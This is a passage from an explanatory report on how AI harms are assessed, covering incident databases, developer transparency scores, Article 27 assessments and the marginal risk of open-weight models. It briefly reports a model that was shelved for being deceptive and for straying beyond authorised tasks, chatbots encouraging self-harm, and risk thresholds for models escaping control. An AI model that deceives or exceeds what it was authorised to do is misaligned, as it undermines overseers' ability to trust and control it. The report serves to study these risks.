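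Company policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises particular safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model is too dangerous for an ordinary release if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model had reached this level, the company would have to block related requests and better protect the model's weights against theft before releasing it.

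Most thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. The frameworks contain little about jobs or discrimination, for several reasons. A single biological attack could kill so many people that nobody would want to wait for evidence from use, and testing a model's knowledge gives at least some warning. No laboratory test shows when a model starts to lower clerks' wages. Laws against discrimination already apply to employers, whatever software they use.

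Still, those laws mostly cover one employer's conduct at a time, and they don't show how a widely used model is changing a labour market. A company could truthfully report that its model had crossed none of the company's thresholds even while the model was widening the gap between groups of pupils across a country.

### Who knows the model and who knows the use

A developer knows its model's test results, safeguards and training data, but usually not who will use it or for what. Deployers know the people involved, such as their own staff, customers or pupils, but have little means of examining the model. The Code allows for providers' limited knowledge. They must explain their assumptions about future uses, but need to document how the model fits into other products only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

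Suppose a public school in Europe bought the homework tutor, and the tutor also graded pupils' work. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in education is high-risk, but one that evaluates learning outcomes probably would be. The model's developer would have tested whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The tutoring company would know the tutor's average grading accuracy, and the school would know which pupils wrote in a minority dialect. From December 2027 the school would have to describe the risks to those pupils. If the tutoring company had never broken down its results by dialect, the school would have no figure to put in its assessment, and Article 27 would not require the school to run that test itself.

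Under EU law, some information does pass from developers to deployers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code's transparency chapter commits model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Gao reports that these companies can now complain to the AI Office if the documentation is inadequate. Under the amended act, a model's supplier and the provider of a high-risk system that uses the model must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's provider needs.

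Similarly, when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should make this change. The exemption is reasonable for a small supplier that never intended its product to be used in court, but it also gives suppliers an easy way to avoid disclosure.

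Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under that rule, the tutoring company would test for the dialect gap, because it can run thousands of questions through the product and the school cannot.

The rule works less well for effects that no single organisation can see. If a thousand schools buy tutors built on the same model, each can find a small problem in its own use while the same error affects pupils in all of them. Neither Article 27 nor Article 55 requires anyone to combine the schools' findings.

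### Whether assessments change decisions

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

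This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to stop a release even when it has a commercial reason to go ahead, but weaker evidence that the wider system of assessment works. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't easily tell how close its earlier models came to failing. The reported findings also concern the model's behaviour, which is the first step between its capabilities and their effects on society, and include no estimate of how many people the model would have harmed.

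The setback delayed OpenAI's new models only briefly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). OpenAI (November 2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. That would mean the effect goes beyond one model, but this is the company's own account.

Tests can also change how a company releases a model without stopping the release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did so before anyone had shown harm. Whether governments should require such precautions is disputed.

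No record exists yet for discrimination and the other harms that Article 27 covers. Once the duty applies, national authorities will receive deployers' results and could count how many organisations changed or abandoned a system after assessing it. To do so, they would also need to know what those organisations had planned beforehand, which is not among the six required parts of the assessment.

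## Kinds of evidence and who produces them

Someone who says that chatbots are making fraud worse could mean at least five things: that the harm is possible (a chatbot could write a convincing scam email), has happened (criminals have stolen money with one), is common (they do so often), is caused by the model (the victims would have kept their money without it), or will increase (losses will grow). Claims about benefits can be divided the same way. Good evidence for one kind of claim is often useless for another, and different people produce the evidence for each kind.

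| Kind of evidence | Who usually produces it | Claim it supports best | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Developers and academics | The harm is possible | Towards whatever is easy to score |
| Adversarial testing | Developers and specialist testers | The harm is possible despite safeguards | Depends on the testers' skill and time |
| Experiments with people | Academics, sometimes developers | The model causes the effect | Volunteers, short tasks, artificial settings |
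| Usage logs | Companies that host a model | The use is common | Only the host's own users, and only until they log off |
| Incident reports | Journalists, volunteers, companies | The harm has happened | Towards dramatic events and famous companies |
| Official statistics | Government agencies | The harm is common or growing, whatever the cause | Slow, and rarely record whether AI was involved |
| Expert judgement | Panels of specialists | The harm will grow | Depends on who is on the panel |

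### Testing the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anybody can repeat it cheaply, so it is good for comparing models or checking whether a new version is worse than the last one. The homework tutor's dialect gap is a benchmark result, so it doesn't show how many pupils end up with a wrong explanation. A benchmark may also fail to measure what it is named after.

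Developers choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, compared what the developers of seven well-known models had reported. Almost all gave results on the same tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Results on shared tests of fairness, security and truthfulness were mostly missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two. Stanford HAI points out that companies test for these things internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The difficulty is partly technical, because a measure of fairness that works for a hiring tool may not suit a tool for diagnosing patients.

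In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. One success proves that a failure is possible, but an unsuccessful attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a more skilled or patient tester might succeed. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model did worse against prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. Neither result measures how often the models cause harm in practice, because the benchmark's makers chose which prompts counted as ordinary, and most users would never write the adversarial ones.

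### Observing the people who use it

An experiment with people is the most direct way to show that a model causes an effect. If researchers randomly assign some pupils to use an AI tutor, they can attribute any later difference in exam results to the tutor if it is larger than chance would produce. But participants may be paid volunteers who spend an hour on an artificial task, which is too little time to observe a habit that takes a year to form. Ethics also rules out many experiments on harm, such as those that would require researchers to defraud pensioners.

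Usage logs record what people typed and how the model replied. They are the best evidence on whether a use is common, but they also contain medical worries, company secrets and names, so companies can't simply publish them. Anthropic built a system called Clio to analyse its logs without staff reading individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system drops groups with too few people, and analysts see the description and size of each remaining group.

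*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls Anthropic a leader in this area for publishing findings from a million consumer conversations. Outsiders can also collect logs. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) cites WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. Researchers can read the conversations in WildChat, which they can't do with Anthropic's Clio, but people planning fraud are unlikely to share theirs.

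OpenAI's logs have produced figures on suicidal conversations that no journalist could have found in the news. In October 2025, the company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December. At OpenAI's reported rate, nearly 1.3 million people a week would have such conversations. But the logs don't show who went on to harm themselves, or whether the conversation made that more or less likely. OpenAI also decides what counts as a sign of intent, and it warns that small differences in how it measures something so rare can change the result a lot.

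Logs cover only the services a company hosts. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model at home leaves no record with the developer.

### Official statistics and expert judgement

Official statistics, such as crime figures and employment surveys, cover whole populations, and agencies collect them in much the same way each year. They can show that fraud losses are high or rising, but rarely why. For example, a police form will record how much a victim lost, but probably not whether a chatbot wrote the scam email, which the victim wouldn't know.

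Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports for vehicles, as the strongest evidence for monitoring harm from AI. They say such sources rarely exist. The next best option is to combine partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure by the share of people in a survey who say that scammers have contacted them.

Mengesha and colleagues rank expert judgement below both logs and statistics, because the answer depends on who is on the panel. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of a hundred, or if the experts can't agree on a range. This rule is sensible for describing the present but harder to apply to the future, because there are no logs or statistics for next year's losses and somebody has to judge whether a past trend will continue. The people who know most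 about a risk often chose to study it because it worried them, which may push their estimates up.

### Why an incident count is not a rate

An incident report describes a case when an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Two public databases collect most of these reports. Volunteers submit mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and sort news stories in many languages. Unlike a benchmark, a well-documented incident proves that a kind of harm has happened.

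Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, against a six-month average of 326. These increases do not by themselves show that AI became more harmful.

To turn a count into a rate, we need a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. If people used AI systems twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, 362 incidents would mean 22% fewer incidents per use. Nobody knows how much use actually changed, and it isn't clear what to count as use. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla as the company with the most incidents in the database, followed by Facebook. Miles driven would be a reasonable denominator for cars and hours of use for social media, but we can't add miles to hours to get one denominator for the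 whole database.

Counts show a trend only if reporting is also steady. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to meet its definition of an incident. The pensioner's £2,000 would probably fail at the second filter. The dialect gap might fail at the first, because no single pupil can see it.

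The effects of these filters multiply, so small changes in reporting can greatly change the number of cases in the database. If half the cases got through each filter, fewer than 2% would reach the database. If journalists became more interested in AI and the share rose to 60% at every filter, the count would triple even though the amount of harm stayed the same.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, explains that public attention to AI increases reporting, but that individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Other sources of evidence have different biases. A company's own figures on abuse depend on how much it spends on detection, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on lawyers' interest.

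The databases cover some places and companies much better than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that 46.9% of the incidents in another collection, AIAAIC, were from the United States and only 5.9% from China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built from media reports over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This may be because OpenAI has caused more harm, has more users, or gets more press coverage.

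The number of articles submitted about an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it received. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific volunteer often submits most of them. One such volunteer said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

Editors keep adding incidents from earlier years, so the 2025 total may still grow. The OECD's software may count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

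In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count can diverge from a rate. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where people in the United States sought support for either. For this estimate, they combined OpenAI's published figures with data on web traffic and user numbers.

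| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Six times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these figures, a company could truthfully say that chatbots had become safer per conversation, and a campaigner that they were giving more bad replies than ever. The incident count supports neither statement well. Of the 12 entries for 2025, only six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, while three were reports of safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem. In the OECD monitor, the researchers found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general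 stories left only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimates are rough too. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every company's chatbot and to both years, so the estimated number of conversations rises only because the number of users did. The share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations and may be too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, the researchers gave a weight of about 59% to the conclusion that use had grown while the rate of bad replies fell, 10% to both having grown, and 32% to it being impossible to tell.

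Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers know how many people they asked. In a McKinsey survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI reports, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the count in the AI Incident Database rose by more than half. Among the organisations that reported incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These answers also depend on managers, who may not know about every incident or may not want to admit to one.

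Incident databases still give a minimum count of cases, once editors have removed duplicates. Compulsory reporting should raise that minimum, but the public may not see the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports of serious incidents that companies send to the authorities. Companies' internal records are even harder to use because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, outsiders can't analyse them or hold developers accountable for what is in them.

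### What developers publish about their own models

For their review of 186 release reports and 248 later sources, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. For each of the seven base-level categories, they scored a report from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that the report contained no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "We check for X".
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
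- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison probably favors third parties, because Reuel and colleagues gave a developer's release report a zero for every category it left out but found outside studies by searching for each category by name, and an academic paper about bias naturally covers bias in detail. The developers' average is still low on its own, since a vague mention in every category would have scored higher. Only 8.06% of first-party reports included anything about the workers who label data and moderate content, and third parties had published almost nothing about them either.

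Developers used to report more about environmental costs and bias. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. The score for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. The 2022 group had only four models, so the exact size of the fall means little. But new companies entering the market don't fully explain it, because Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, and only vaguely for its most recent one.

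The interviews suggest that some of this was deliberate. One person at a company said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, they affect business metrics or regulation requires them. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Hateful and violent output gets more attention because companies worry about their reputations. Other interviewees blamed a shortage of staff and good tests.

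Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is. But a lack of good methods is a weak explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown they could do it. It is a better explanation of why they have never reported well on privacy and labour.

The study scored developers on how much detail they reported, not on whether their tests were sound. A developer could get a 3 for fully describing a badly designed test, while one that ran excellent tests but kept the results private would get a 0.

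Wan and colleagues assessed a wider range of disclosures by 13 companies, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies met only 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact, such as who uses the model and in which products.

The 17-point fall overstates how much companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Seven of the nine companies in both editions got lower scores in 2025, so new entrants can't fully explain the fall, but stricter indicators could explain much of it. Specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of change. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in the 2024 edition but not in 2025,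 and OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.

A company can score high without telling the public much, because it can earn points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the business that has it. IBM and Writer scored best on usage data, but both sell mainly to other businesses and say they lack important information about how those customers use their models.

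The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concentrated on evidence from after release, reviewing more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers. It found that the leading providers had made significant progress in sharing information about usage, and that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. This is compatible with the low average in the Transparency Index, because a few companies publish far more than the rest.

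The prevalence of these harms remains unknown. Providers report sexual abuse images of children that people upload or generate, but Partnership on AI could not find out how common other kinds of misuse are. Providers warn of risks to entry-level workers but haven't published research on the risk of abuse for workers in their own supply chains. More information now goes to governments in private, which may help regulators, but a school district choosing an AI tutor can't see it.

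### What outsiders can measure and what only developers can disclose

Anyone with access to a model can test whether it repeats stereotypes, writes hateful text or gives worse answers in one dialect. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders cover these subjects more thoroughly than developers do. Outsiders can also survey users, run experiments and study official statistics without the developer's help. But they tend to focus on popular models. Models from the United States receive the most evaluations, followed by Chinese ones, and less prominent models may get very few.

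Only the developer's records show where the training data came from, who labelled it and for what pay, how much computing power the developer used, and what it all cost. Outsiders can sometimes estimate part of this. For example, they can measure the electricity a downloadable model uses to answer one question, but to calculate the total they need to know how many questions people ask, which most companies don't publish. Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed complained that some suppliers of computing power won't even reveal a data centre's zip code.

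Evidence gathered after a model's release is also hard to share. Pratt and Tanjaya explain that privacy rules or competition may prevent companies that build products on a model from sharing their usage data, and that researchers and policymakers often can't access any of it. Since nobody has agreed who should document what, each organisation can blame another for the gap.

The company that runs the homework tutor has the pupils' conversations, and the school has their exam results. To find out whether the dialect gap was lowering anyone's grades, a researcher would need permission from the company, the school and the parents to match each pupil's conversations to their results.

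## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk with a model minus the risk under a stated baseline, which is the situation without the model or with a different release of it. It can be negative, for example if a model helps banks catch fraudsters more than it helps the fraudsters. Assessors have to choose a baseline however much data they have. Even with every pupil's exam results and conversations with an AI homework tutor, a researcher couldn't work out the tutor's effect on grades without deciding what the pupils would otherwise have used, such as a textbook, a rival company's tutor or no help at all.

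Marginal risk comes up most often in disputes about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer loses control of such a model on release, so critics want to know beforehand how much risk the release would add. Supporters often reply that people could already do much of the same harm with other tools.

### One release, three baselines

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new language model, and analysts expect phishing to cost people in one country £150 million a year afterwards. Assume that criminals always use the best tool they can get. With these invented numbers, the marginal risk of the release depends on the baseline:

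| Baseline | Yearly loss under the baseline | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and older software only | £100 million | £50 million |
| Closed chatbots, which refuse some requests | £130 million | £20 million |
| A slightly weaker open model that anyone can already download | £145 million | £5 million |

All three answers are correct. If the weaker open model is already out, the company needs the £5 million figure for its decision, because cancelling the release would save that much a year. A government that wants to know what language models have done to fraud needs the £50 million figure. A claim that a model's "marginal risk is low" means very little without a stated baseline.

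*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk as absolute amounts rather than percentages, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Developers have used several baselines. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI. Laboratory trials of what people can do with a model usually compare it with internet search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a comparison with other available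 models could be more useful for a decision about one release.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), a group of 25 researchers, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor of phishing would go through the steps like this:

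1. *Identify the threat.* The assessor says who would do what, and with what resources. For example, criminals with little technical skill might have a model write personalised emails.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* This means finding out how much phishing already costs people without open models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and fraud laws all belong here.
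4. *Give evidence of added risk.* The assessor shows that the model lets criminals do something new, or gets them past the defences. A model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing.
5. *Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Email companies might improve their filters, perhaps with the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* These could include how fast models will get cheaper and how quickly criminals will adopt them.

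The fourth step allows more than one baseline, so an assessor can also compare open release with a restricted release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe.

### What seven earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven studies against these steps, choosing one study for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models. Only one covered all six steps.

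| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | Something the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | None | How well email services already stop such messages |
| Cyberattacks | None | How common attacks with malicious software already are |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of spreading the content, and whether it persuades anyone |
| Biological weapons | None | A comparison with information on the internet |
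| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Much direct comparison with closed models |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | A comparison with closed models or with Photoshop |
| Sexual abuse images of children | Full | Nothing that the six steps require |

The complete study began by measuring a baseline and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. It gave evidence that most of these images came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and that people had disabled the model's watermarking. It also explained how a surge of such images would burden the moderators and police who look for real children.

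Kapoor and colleagues caution that the six gaps don't necessarily mean a study is flawed, but an incomplete study cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk to society, or that the risk is low. They also didn't limit their review to studies that compared open models with something else, so some studies were marked down for omitting a comparison they weren't designed to make. The result is therefore better evidence of which questions researchers had asked by 2023 than of how dangerous open models are.

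Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The paper gives reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### Two cases with opposite verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In one, the automated detection of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low.

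Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzing software, which feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input to see whether it breaks. They also had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Companies used several layers of protection and paid outsiders to report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They gave some code with a known flaw to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both found the flaw. Closing a model may not help much, because a request to check code for flaws looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

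They expected defenders to benefit from the same tools, based on three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in the other case, sexual images of real people altered or generated without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But once somebody has fine-tuned an open model for it, users with no special skill can make images of a specific person. Developers of closed models can block these requests, but users can easily remove the safeguards from open models. Several incidents with real victims had already been documented.

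Defence was also much harder, because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone and nobody can realistically withdraw them. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was feasible to act against specially adapted models and against distribution, though people can still share images through encrypted or anonymous services.

The difference between the cases comes largely from the third and fifth steps. A software company can run the model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds, but a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her can't use the image model to undo the harm. A capability test would miss this because it would show only that one model finds flaws and the other makes realistic pictures.

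### The verdict on software flaws, two years later

Models have become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws since 2024. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 models in 2026, including open ones, and all completed its vulnerability research tasks. Half could also write a working exploit without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that a year earlier, 55% of models failed the basic research tasks and 93% failed to develop exploits.

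The number of known flaws has grown with this ability, but attacks have grown more slowly. Google's security researchers examined both trends in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Still, it counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

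Other companies' counts differ. Cyber Daily reports that Rapid7 found disclosures of severe flaws doubled in a year, while the number of flaws confirmed as exploited fell slightly, to 40. None of these figures measures damage, since one flaw might affect ten firms and another a million.

Most of them also concern a different threat from the one Kapoor and colleagues assessed, which was attackers finding flaws for themselves. The closest measure of that threat is the number of "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Google's count rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a figure from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% of those flaws by the day they were published, down from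 29% in 2025. This is weak and mixed evidence of a change, and neither source establishes how many of the attackers used open models.

Of the three assumptions, the one about access has held, but defenders' lead has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there is no longer much point in limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. But limiting access is still useful if defenders make good use of the months they have left.

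Defenders have used the new models well for finding flaws but less well for fixing them. According to The Next Web, Google itself found most of the flaws it fixed in a recent update of its Chrome browser, and attackers never get to use a flaw that the maker finds and repairs first. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the models have sped up discovery without speeding up repairs. Kapoor and colleagues were therefore only half right to assume that defenders would invest in using the tools to update their security practices, since many organisations are still slow to install fixes that already exist.

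It's too early to say whether the balance between attack and defence has changed dramatically. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks the best models currently help defenders more. He found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. That sample includes only disclosed flaws, so it would miss any that criminals found with AI and kept secret. Attackers have also become faster, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

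Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in attacks comes from flaws that are already public, and that attackers may be using AI to study the fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

The 2024 verdict was reasonable for its narrow subject, and the later evidence doesn't overturn it. But it now depends on a lead of a few months, and it never covered cyberattacks in general. Kapoor and colleagues complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. Attacks on known flaws need their own six-step assessment, and its result could easily be different. Determining the marginal risk of open weights would require measuring how many of these attacks would have happened if only closed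 models existed, and nobody has done that yet.

### How small increases add up

In the phishing example, the new model added £5 million a year to losses of £145 million. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than £10 million. If ten companies in turn publish slightly better models, each adding £5 million, every release passes, but annual losses rise to £195 million, nearly twice the £100 million that phishing cost before language models.

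Critics see this as the main weakness of marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how total risk across the industry could rise undetected if companies keep moving their baselines. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps. A model that adds £12 million would fail the regulator's test, but the company could reach the same total with two releases that add £6 million each.

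OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a baseline can move. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with models that people could already use, including open ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI gave this comparison more importance than in earlier releases because the model's weights would be public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach as a moving target. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. The next developer could include all of these models in its baseline.

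Some companies have gone further and allowed themselves weaker safeguards if a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues found that six companies' safety policies, as of October 2025, referred at least implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

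The reasoning makes sense if criminals can switch freely to the riskier model. Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know about that model or may find it hard to run, and that they may be able to do more with two models than with one. The reasoning fails completely for accidents. If a company relaxes the safeguards that stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, its users are in more danger, whatever its competitors do.

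A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show how much risk has accumulated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that using one could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with fewer safeguards. This is a fair point about a single release, because holding back a model that adds almost no risk will prevent almost no harm, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring the total. Assessors can report both figures, as the table does for phishing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers say which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

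### What the subtraction leaves out

Comparing fixed and moving baselines doesn't help if the risk was intolerable at the start. *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This risk would not become acceptable if another laboratory turned out to have equally poor security.

One commenter thought the post misrepresented why people work on advanced AI, but offered a calculation that shows how misleading a small marginal risk can be. In it, each of three companies independently has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe with *n* companies is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which is 72% with one, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third company adds less than three percentage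 points, so it could truthfully call its marginal risk small, even though it is taking part in something that will probably kill everyone.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems still hold all of them liable.

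Defenders of marginal risk can accept all this, because subtracting the baseline was only meant to estimate how much one decision changes the risk. It can't establish that the resulting world is safe, or who is to blame for any harm in it.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method starts by naming a threat, so it can't account for a harm that nobody has thought of. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages and watching what happens. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing larger versions between February and November 2019, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. But a staged release only helps with harms that appear quickly.

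The method also doesn't weigh a model's benefits, or what people lose when it is withheld. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that restricting open models would leave users dependent on a few large companies, and notes that developers had already shared 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models. That number shows that people wanted to adapt the models, but it doesn't measure how much anyone benefited. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented. Benefits also need a baseline. If the homework tutor raises scores by six points compared with no tutor, but a rival product would have raised them by five, the district gains only one point by choosing it.

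Finally, a demand for evidence of marginal risk can favour whoever controls that evidence. Before a release, usually only the developer can test the model. Afterwards, anyone can test an open model's abilities, but no one can watch what people do with it on their own computers. A critic may therefore be unable to complete the fourth step even if the risk is real. AI Frontiers replies that restricting a general-purpose technology should require confident evidence, as it would for electricity or the web. But it accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release if necessary. These would give critics some of the evidence they lack, though only about what the model can do.

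### The American report on open weights

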